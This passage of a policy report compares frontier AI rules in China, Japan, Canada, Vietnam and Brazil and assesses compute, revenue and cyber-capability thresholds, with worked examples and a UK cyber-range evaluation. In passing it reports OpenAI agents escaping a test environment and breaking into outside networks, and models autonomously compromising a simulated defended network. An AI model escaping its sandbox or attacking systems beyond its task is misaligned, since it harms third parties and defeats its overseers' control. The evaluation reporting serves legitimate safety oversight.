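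Some of the framework's remedies are thin. It warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its remedy is to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models. Carnegie finds this remedy unsatisfying but considers it significant that the framework admits the risk. That seems right, since the Chinese government has strong reasons to promote open models and could easily have left the risk out.

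The government replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of its annual cybersecurity week. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presents the risks of AI agents as a central reason for the update. Days earlier, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

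Specialists disagree about whether binding rules cover agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the Chinese system reaches them "not at all". *Boiling the Frog* argues that agents overlap with generative AI services, which need an assessment before launch. These views are compatible, because a company that offers an agent to the public probably has to file it, but the assessment looks mainly at what the agent writes. An agent that breaks into a database could therefore do well in the assessment if its text is polite and lawful.

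The planned mandatory standard for agents could fix this. A standards body has also published a report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight further standards, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. *Boiling the Frog* describes an approach that relies mostly on self-assessment and self-regulation for lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work.

Two other projects are modest. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the state was building a benchmark for large models, and named data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements) as the concerns. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists guidelines for responding to security emergencies in generative AI services. Companies that follow them will be better prepared, but the guidelines are only guidance.

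### Internal deployment and open weights

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to internal research and use, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes.

A laboratory in Beijing could train a model that is excellent at hacking and use it for six months to write the laboratory's own software without any assessment or filing. Neither would be required even if the model escaped its test environment and attacked someone else's network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Ordinary law on hacking might apply afterwards. China's ethics review for technology is the only existing procedure that might apply earlier, and *Boiling the Frog* describes it as covering AI systems and models broadly. However, an ethics committee inside the company is a much weaker check than a regulator.

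Open-weight release is a bigger gap in practice, because most of the best Chinese models are open. Publishing model weights online doesn't obviously count as providing a service that generates content. Most large developers also run a public chatbot and file it with the CAC, but that chatbot often has filters that the downloadable weights lack.

DeepSeek's new risk policy deals with exactly this problem. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company published a summary of the policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release openly in all four areas, without the safeguards that protect its online service. It then compares the model with others:

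- *L1:* The model is weaker in that area than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights after the usual safety assessments.
- *L2:* The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. Release requires further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from the company's ethics committee.
- *L3:* The model matches or beats the frontier. Release also requires evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the company's red lines.

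Comparing models this way makes sense because releasing one that is weaker than what criminals can already download adds little danger. But the ceiling for L1 rises each time any company releases a stronger open model, so a model that would have needed committee approval in January may not need it in June. If several developers used the same method, they could reach a very dangerous level through small steps that each look harmless. The red lines are supposed to prevent this, but DeepSeek applies them itself. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams, and inviting outside experts is optional.

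Other Chinese developers have also become more cautious. Concordia AI's autumn briefs mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on offensive hacking in Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance. These steps are voluntary, and Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

The government has reasons not to restrict the open release of models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* cites the goodwill, investment and cloud business that open models can bring. Chip shortages also make it hard for Chinese companies to serve every user themselves. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, the government may introduce "tiered governance", with rules that vary by risk. It has not done so yet.

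### Registration under the export control draft

Trade law may give the Chinese government its first notice of a powerful open-weight release. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict. It includes 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. Comments closed on 15 November and the list is still a draft, but a duty to register exports has applied since it was announced.

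A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination country, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The form shows the government who is getting a model but doesn't require safety tests.

The draft also contains a compute threshold, which China's domestic rules lack. According to Rong (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. South Korea uses the same compute threshold but also requires a model to meet its other conditions, so the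 Chinese test is much easier to meet.

The controls would not cover access through an app, a website or an API, or technology that is already public. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that companies releasing restricted AI technology as open source would get automatic licences more or less as soon as they report. These licences wouldn't block any releases, but companies would have to report before the weights were public. Officials would then have a chance to ask questions, which they don't have under the filing rules.

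The spokesperson gave safety reasons for the controls, including preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Tools that generate and mutate malicious code would be on the banned list, and AI-assisted methods of finding vulnerabilities would be on the restricted list. If the list takes effect in this form, offensive hacking will be the severe AI risk that binding Chinese rules address most clearly. The controls would apply only when the technology crosses the border, so a company could still build the same tool for use in China.

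### Content control or safety oversight

China's system can be interpreted as a way to control what people read. A service's ability to influence public opinion triggers registration and security assessment, the standard starts with political content, and the public sees almost none of the evidence from the assessments. The binding tests would not show whether a model can design a virus.

The other reading is that China already has the regulatory machinery that other governments are still debating. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats the Interim Measures as a foundation for emergency preparedness because they establish government oversight and require evaluation before deployment. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes the same point in its title. The CAC has the right to see a model, but its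 tests are worse than those of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no such right.

The first reading is accurate about the system today, and the second about how quickly it could change. Without a new law, the standards committee could add tests for hacking and bioweapons to the next version of the standard, and companies would have to pass them to launch a chatbot. People who understand weapons would have to write and mark these tests, and the pass mark would have to be much stricter than it is now. The tests still wouldn't cover internal deployment or models released only as weights, because the Measures don't apply to either.

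Chinese companies frequently release strong models even though they must pass a test before release, which weakens the usual argument that such tests slow companies down. Seth Hays, who writes a newsletter on AI policy in Asia, told AFP in The Star that what stands out is "how regulated it is, despite the innovation happening". But the Chinese test covers content, and developers can largely pass it with filters. A serious test for dangerous abilities might take longer.

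Filling the remaining gaps would probably take a statute. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed model AI laws, the latest from Nanjing University. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from early November, says officials are preparing legislation and safety standards that would cover AI from development onward. If "development" includes models not yet used outside the company, the new rules would cover internal deployment for the first time. The officials gave no date and published no text.

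## Japan, Canada, Vietnam and Brazil: countries with few frontier developers

Japan, Canada, Vietnam and Brazil have to write rules mostly for foreign companies, unlike China, which writes them mainly for its own frontier developers. These foreign companies may have no staff in the country and could stop selling there if the rules became too burdensome. Japan and Vietnam have AI laws in force, while Canada and Brazil still have only bills. Among these laws and bills, only Brazil's clearly has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it defines that risk without a compute threshold.

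| Country | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What brings a company under it | Strongest response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | In force since June 2025 | Developing, selling or using AI in business | Advice and publicity |
| Canada | Bill C-34 | Proposed | Running a chatbot or other listed service, usually with enough users | Compliance orders and fines |
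| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026, with grace periods into 2027 | Any AI activity in Vietnam, with duties that depend on risk | Suspension of the system |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 | Passed by the Senate, before the Chamber of Deputies | Developing, distributing or using AI in Brazil | Fines and suspension |

### Japan: a duty to cooperate, without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, which calls the law "innovation-first". In early 2024 the government had still signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Japan's Cabinet Office says the law is needed because Japan lags behind in developing and using AI and many citizens are concerned about it. The Act sets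 no duties specifically for the most powerful models, and such duties would do nothing to reduce the lag.

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone else who uses AI in their business, from a frontier developer to a bakery that answers emails with a chatbot. The definition seems to include companies that use a model only internally, which South Korea's wording may leave out. The Act doesn't mention foreign companies, but discussions in parliament indicated that it should apply to them, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

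Under Article 7, all these businesses "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. Universities and research institutes only have to "endeavor" to cooperate, so the stronger wording for businesses looks deliberate. But the Act doesn't define cooperation. It doesn't require a safety framework, model report, incident report or any other specific document, and it sets no deadlines. It names transparency as a principle and requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The government can use those guidelines to ask companies to disclose more.

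Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which people have misused AI and harmed citizens' rights or interests, and then to give companies guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". The Act doesn't expressly allow the government to publish a company's name, though some accounts describe Article 16 as a power to name and shame. To name a company, the government would have to rely on its general role of providing information or on the phrase "other necessary measures". The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, can also ask private companies for help when it finds this "particularly necessary", but it can't compel them.

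If Japan's government asked an American developer for its test results on hacking and the developer refused, the developer would arguably be breaking Article 7. The government could advise the developer to reconsider and could tell the public what had happened, but the Act provides no fine and no way to suspend the service. South Korea can suspend a dangerous service, and Japan's lack of that power matters far more than its lack of a fine, since a fine as small as South Korea's wouldn't worry a frontier developer.

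Publicity could still work quite well against a developer that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, since few of them would want a supplier in a public dispute with the prime minister. It would work much less well against a laboratory that publishes its model weights and has no Japanese customers. The government also has to know about a problem before it can publicise it. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Japanese government portal instead of an Australian one, officials could have studied the incident under Article 16, but the Act would not have obliged OpenAI to tell them about it.

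The Act may become stricter. It requires the government to review how the law is working, taking international trends into account, and to act on the results if necessary, but it sets no date for the review. The international trend since June 2025 has been towards stricter rules, and a duty to report serious incidents would be a modest first step.

### Canada: duties for chatbots

Canada's first AI bill came closer to frontier regulation than its current bill does. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27 of 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, and in late 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued before the House of Commons had passed it.

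Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which culture minister Marc Miller introduced on 10 June 2026, is aimed at online harms. It follows another online harms bill, C-63, and adds a category of "regulated chatbot services", meaning conversational AI systems, according to privacylawyer.ca (2026). The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies the bill on the grounds that voluntary action by digital services has not kept up with online harms and that Canadians expect stronger oversight, especially where children are concerned.

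Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that the duties generally apply to a service of a listed type if it has enough users, though a service can also qualify in other ways. Coverage does not depend on training compute or dangerous capabilities. A companion app built on a small, old model could therefore be covered if it was popular with teenagers, while a far more capable model sold only to laboratories, with no public chatbot, probably would not be.

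To Do Canada lists the main duties. A chatbot service would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully. It would also have to be open about its "crisis-reporting thresholds", presumably the point at which the company alerts the police or emergency services about a user. All regulated services would publish Digital Safety Plans explaining how they identify, assess and address risks, and accredited researchers could access some of the services' data.

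A Digital Safety Plan resembles a safety framework but covers different risks. It would address harm done through conversation, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager. The frontier laws of New York and Illinois mostly don't cover this serious problem because it falls far short of their definition of catastrophic risk.

C-34 would cover frontier risks only in limited cases. If a public chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, its operator might have failed to reduce the risk of harmful content, depending on how the final law defines that term. But the bill would not obviously require a developer to prevent or report the theft of model weights, which involves no conversation with a user. The same is true if an experimental agent escapes from a test environment and attacks another company's network, because this involves no such conversation either and the agent isn't a service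 offered to Canadians.

Enforcement would be much stronger in Canada than in Japan. A new Digital Safety Commission could carry out audits and inspections, issue compliance orders and impose fines. It could fine a foreign chatbot company that ignored an order, but collecting the money would be harder if the company had no Canadian office or assets. Enforcement would be hardest against a small foreign company running a free chatbot.

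None of this applies yet. During the summer, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) page showed the bill at second reading in the House of Commons, when members first debate a bill's principles, with no debate recorded. If C-34 passes, Canada will at least have a regulator used to reading companies' risk plans, and a later government could ask it to look at severe risks too. The Commission would need very different staff for that, because someone who understands online bullying can't necessarily judge a test for bioweapons.

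### Vietnam: three levels of risk

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. But a developer that complies in Europe may not comply in Vietnam. Baker McKenzie (2026) warn that the two laws differ in many ways despite their similarities, and that the government still had to clarify several vague points.

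Vietnam's National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI systems in the country. It sorts systems into three levels:

- *High risk:* the system could seriously harm people's lives, health or rights, or the public interest or national security.
- *Medium risk:* the system could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output.
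- *Low risk:* everything else.

The provider classifies its own system by risk and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems must also be assessed for compliance with the legal requirements. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, and companies must report serious incidents to the authorities.

The EU's Act also has risk levels based on how people use AI, but it adds separate rules for general-purpose models. Vietnam seems to have borrowed only the risk levels. None of its three levels depends on training compute or on how a model compares with its rivals. Decree 142, which implements the law and took effect on 1 May 2026, appears not to use these criteria either. Morrison Foerster describe the decree as applying to all providers, developers, deployers and users, including foreign ones, without mentioning model size.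 They say the law itself regulates AI's output, its use and its risks to society, which may explain why it has no frontier tier.

A general chatbot built on a frontier model is hard to classify under this scheme. It fits the medium-risk level well because people can mistake its output for human work, but it could also be high risk if the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid and so threaten national security. The provider makes the first decision and has an obvious reason to choose the level with fewer duties. A compute threshold would leave it much less room to argue about which rules apply.

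Vietnam's requirements for foreign companies also depend more on a system's risk level than on the company's size. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system must be certified before use, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A small foreign company with one high-risk medical tool could need a contact in Vietnam, while a frontier developer with millions of Vietnamese users might not if its chatbot counted as medium risk. South Korea instead bases its requirement for a domestic representative on revenue and user numbers.

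If a serious incident occurs, the authorities can require a company to suspend or withdraw the system. A foreign developer that refused would risk losing the Vietnamese market. The contact point makes such an order easier to deliver, but, as in Britain, officials could act more easily against a model's local users than against its developer abroad.

The law is in force, but many companies don't have to comply fully yet. Baker McKenzie reports that most providers and deployers of existing systems have a grace period until 1 March 2027, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. It is unclear whether a frontier developer's chatbot that was available in Vietnam before March 2026 still counts as an existing system after the developer changes its model, which has probably happened several times since. If it does, the developer could offer its most capable model to Vietnamese users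 during the grace period. If it doesn't, the grace period is of little use to the companies that update most often.

### Brazil: systemic risk without a compute threshold

Brazil's Bill 2338 comes closest of the four to having a frontier tier. The text published by the National Congress (2024) defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale data and able to perform a wide variety of tasks. It defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose, generative system with "a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights".

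*Complementação de voto*, a 2024 report by Eduardo Gomes, the senator responsible for Brazil's AI bill, describes systemic risk as a filter for deciding which general-purpose AI models face additional duties. These duties mostly concern documentation. Before releasing such a model commercially, its developer would have to document the tests it ran and the risks it could not remove. More generally, the bill would require reports of serious incidents, create a public database of high-risk systems, and give people the right to know when they are interacting with AI.

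Brazil's definition starts from the effects on people's rights, while the EU uses the same phrase but starts from a model's capabilities. Brazil's approach is helpful in that a model trained with modest compute can qualify if it does widespread harm. But a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model has a "significant impact", and fundamental rights range from privacy to life. A model that spreads political lies and one that can design a virus might both qualify, although they need very different tests. The regulator would have to supply the detail.

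Gomes also removed large-scale use as a criterion for deciding which systems are high-risk. He argued that most AI systems rely on large volumes of data, so the criterion could burden nearly everyone. But he confuses how much data a model learned from with how many people it affects. A hiring tool used by every large employer in São Paulo deserves more attention than the same tool used in a single shop, regardless of how much data it learned from.

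The Senate also weakened the bill before passing it by making it optional for companies to assess a system's risk before putting it on the market. The bill calls these assessments good practice and offers benefits to companies that do them, such as priority treatment in some procedures. Gomes presented the whole text as deliberately less precautionary than Europe's, with more regulation after the fact and less beforehand. That approach makes sense for a tool whose mistakes someone can correct, but less so for severe risks from a frontier model, especially an open-weight one.

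Research, testing and development before a system reaches the market are exempt, which would leave out much of what happens inside a frontier laboratory. However, testing "under real conditions" must still comply with the law. A regulator could argue that this requirement would cover the OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach, because it was working on the open internet. OpenAI might reply that the agent was only doing research for a training exercise, and it is unclear from the text who would be right.

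FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* gives the maximum fines as R$50 million (about $8 million) or 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 2 per cent would be $200 million, 25 times the fixed amount, so its maximum exposure depends heavily on whether R$50 million caps the percentage-based fine. The sanctions also include suspension of a system.

The bill isn't law, so a developer that refused to do any of this would currently face no penalty under it. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024, and it was still in the Chamber of Deputies in early November 2026. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had agreed on a vote for 27 May 2026, but the vote never took place. In June, Motta said that the Chamber was still working on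 the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

Several things could delay Brazil's AI bill further. It would require AI developers to pay copyright holders (Caldero 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*), and this is likely to be one of its most expensive provisions for foreign companies. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* says the Chamber must also combine the bill with a December 2025 government proposal that would create the regulatory system. The Senate must vote again if the Chamber makes significant changes. The law firm expected the bill to slip to 2027 if the Chamber didn't pass it by August.

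TozziniFreire describes Brazil's data protection authority and sector regulators as moving ahead on AI without a general law, and Startupi reports that the electoral court imposed strict requirements for the 2026 elections. These bodies can deal with a chatbot that misuses personal data or a fake video of a candidate. But without the bill, they would find it much harder to make a foreign laboratory document its tests for severe risks before releasing a model.

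## Compute, money, autonomy and cyber capability as triggers

Brazil's bill would have a regulator decide which models have a significant impact on people's rights. The EU, South Korea and the American states start from a number that a developer can calculate. Depending on the trigger, the same model can bring heavy duties under one law and none under another.

### A model just under 10^26

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) on 4 × 10^13 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute is:

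6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 4 per cent below 10^26 and almost ten times the EU's threshold. The company then trains the model further, perhaps to improve its coding, and uses another 10 per cent, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is now about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

California and New York count later training as well as the original training, so this model crosses the 10^26 threshold partway through the second stage, possibly after the company has released an earlier version. If the company planned the second stage from the start, it arguably began training a frontier model on the first day. Under a law that counted only the original training, the model would stay below the threshold.

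| Case | EU presumption (in force) | California (in force), New York and Illinois (from 2027) | South Korea's compute condition (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, 9.6 × 10^25 | Applies | Below threshold | Not met |
| With later training, 1.06 × 10^26 | Applies | Above threshold | Met, if the draft notice becomes final |
| Same model, company with $20 million in yearly revenue | Applies | Above threshold, lighter duties only | Met, if the draft notice becomes final |
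| Distilled model, 2.4 × 10^24 | Applies, narrowly, once generated text counts | Below threshold | Not met |
| Open-weight release of the full model | No change | No change | No change |

In South Korea the model would also have to meet two other conditions before any duty applied.

### A small company, a distilled model and open weights

The third row assumes the company is a start-up. If it rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at half their peak speed, the original training takes about 54 million chip-hours and costs about $108 million. With $20 million in revenue, the company would have to publish model reports and report incidents in the American states, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. Michigan's bill, which uses a spending threshold, would cover the company if it spent the $108 million within a year. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would keep it in the lowest tier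 until it had spent $1 billion.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose report California's governor requested, advised against triggers based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees. Small developers can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and a huge retailer might be covered just for experimenting with AI. California combined revenue with compute, which solves the problem with retailers but not the one with small developers. Revenue is useful as a trigger because accountants already measure it, but it lags because these laws look at the previous calendar year. A company whose sales rise sharply in February 2027 won't count as a large developer until January 2028.

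Next, the company distils its model by training a smaller one on the large model's outputs. The small model has 4 × 10^10 parameters and learns from 10^13 tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating those tokens with the large model, at about two operations per parameter per token, takes another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU counts this generation but not the large model's training, so the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold.

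In the American states, the small model is far below the threshold. A rival that distilled the large model through its public interface might not be a frontier developer. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* notes that the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from covered ones. The 2026 amendments replaced the Act's definition with one close to California's, which doesn't mention distillation.

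Finally, the company publishes the large model's weights. This adds no compute, so the table doesn't change, though it probably raises the risk more than any earlier step. The company could also release the weights at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and let other people do the last 10 per cent of the training. China's draft export list and DeepSeek's risk policy do treat open release as a reason for a check. The Chinese draft would also restrict the model before its later training if its total parameters, active and inactive, reached 2 trillion.

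### The case for compute

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepted that a trigger based on capabilities would be more direct. But he objected that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen.

Compute avoids this problem, and Bommasani and colleagues add that early notice gives developers time to prepare. Some duties, such as selecting training data carefully, also make sense only if the developer knows in advance that they apply.

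A compute threshold also places the burden on a few companies that can afford it. Belfield expected only a few firms to manage frontier training, once or twice a year each. He was more accurate about the number of firms than the number of training runs. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP from only 12 developers, with its newest entries from mid-2025. The number of companies matters more for the total cost, because a company needs just one safety framework for all its models.

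Compute is also easy to check, as supporters say, but only in some cases. Developers report their own figures, but Ansari points out that cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, and he thinks these records could be used as a check now. These records don't cover a company's own data centres, or training split between several providers.

Billing records also wouldn't settle a close case, though they could expose a secret training run. The bill for the 54 million chip-hours in the example would be the same whether the chips ran at 50 or 55 per cent of their peak speed. At 50 per cent they give 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and at 55 per cent they give 1.06 × 10^26, which is above it.

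### How many models exceed the thresholds

Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch labels speculative. Another 22 models might exceed 10^25. CSIS's later count from Epoch's data was lower, at about 18 and three, which suggests that CSIS counted more strictly.

The estimates are rough. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and in tests this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the example model's actual compute could be anywhere from 4.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26.

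Forecasts suggest that the number of models above compute thresholds will grow fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and over 200 by 2030. It counts a model and its later versions once, so a law that treats each modified version as a new model would cover more. For the EU's threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

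As of December 2026, the EU's presumption probably covers at least several dozen models. The number of models above 10^26 is almost certainly higher than the three that CSIS could document, and may be around thirty. Nobody outside the companies can confirm either figure.

### The case against compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as models of the usual design after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If that saving held at a larger scale, the company in the example could build an equally good model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

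At the same time, training compute for frontier models doubles about every six months, according to an estimate Ansari cites. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while some dangerous ones fall below it. No single threshold can fix both problems, because raising it would miss more dangerous models and lowering it would cover more models that are behind the frontier.

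Developers can also shift compute from training to use. A model may do better if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) says an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go may take only 10^24 in a model that works this way. None of the threshold rules he surveys, including the EU's, attaches a duty to compute used when a model runs. Each use of such an ability costs money, which gives some protection against casual misuse but very little against a criminal who expects to steal millions.

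Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none that developers had disclosed. President Biden's rescinded order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as does a US Treasury rule on investment in China that has been in effect since January 2025. California's law covers only general-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP, so it does not cover a model built solely to design proteins.

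Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold and release worse models. This seems the weakest of the objections. A company at 1.06 × 10^26 operations could get under the threshold by using about 5 per cent less compute, which would hardly affect quality, and a company that wants to lead the field can't stay below it for long.

Together, these objections are a good reason not to use compute to determine which models are dangerous, but they are much weaker against using it as an early sign that someone should examine a model.

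### Which laws have a cyber or autonomy trigger

None of the laws compared here imposes a binding safety duty once a model reaches a set level of hacking ability or autonomy. Most either mention these abilities as harms a developer must consider or leave the matter to officials.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of hacking ability and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission can consider capability tests when it designates a model, but there is no set score |
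| California's SB 53 | In force | Named harms only |
| New York and Illinois acts | Enacted, duties start from January 2027 | Named harms only |
| South Korea, Article 32 | In force | Neither, only a general risk condition |
| South Korea, designation bill | Before the National Assembly | Officials could designate a model that threatens security |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | Capability trigger, using classified benchmarks |
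| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress | Named harms, and a ground for emergency orders |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Officials decide on cyber security grounds, with no set level |
| Australia's six duties | Announced | Trigger not yet chosen |
| China's export list | Draft, registration already required | Covers some hacking tools, but only when they are exported |

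The laws of Japan and Vietnam and the bills in Canada and Brazil contain no such trigger either.

A law can name a harm without making the capability to cause it a trigger. California's law requires large developers to assess the risk of autonomous cyberattacks. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't make its developer a frontier developer, however good it is at hacking, and the law requires no assessment from developers that aren't frontier developers.

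### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Developers have gone further than legislators in defining dangerous levels of ability. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security in two ways. One is to find and develop, without human help, working "zero-day" exploits (which use flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

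Both versions combine hacking skill with autonomy. A model that could break into any system with an expert's guidance might therefore not qualify as Critical. Similarly, the American state laws mostly exclude attacks that a human supervises. DeepSeek's policy covers loss of control separately, but only relative to rival models.

OpenAI also treats uncertainty as a reason for more precautions, which is useful. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company had delayed its forthcoming Astra model because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in testing. OpenAI said, more carefully, that early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it strengthened its safeguards on that basis.

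Reaching the Critical threshold doesn't prevent a release. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the model available to its paying users in October even though it meets the threshold, and that it costs less than its predecessor. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, and price is only a rough guide to it. Still, a cheaper model at this level should worry anyone who expects dangerous abilities to stay in the largest models.

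The company wrote the threshold, runs most of the tests, and decides which safeguards are enough.

### The UK cyber range

An outside check on OpenAI's rating came on 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The institute spent five months building the range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

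Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level.

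The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same results. Testing an open-weight model this way would be realistic, though, because users can remove its safeguards.

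The speed of the change matters most for lawmakers. According to the AI Security Institute, the best model in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the institute's earlier, weakly defended range in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, the much harder range was too easy to separate the best models. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If a statute had named Zero Energy as its official test, Parliament would already need to amend it.

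### How a capability threshold would work in law

A law would first have to specify who does the testing. A private firm or a public institute is more independent than the developer but needs access to the model, including a version without safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues warn about leaving the decision to the developer, citing an earlier AI law in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very few complied.

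The choice of test can determine whether a law covers a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a private company's tests of one of the models that beat the British range. On a set of tasks using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. A law that applied only to models that had solved an Elite challenge would not cover GPT-6 Astra, but a law that applied to models that had broken into a well-protected simulated network would.

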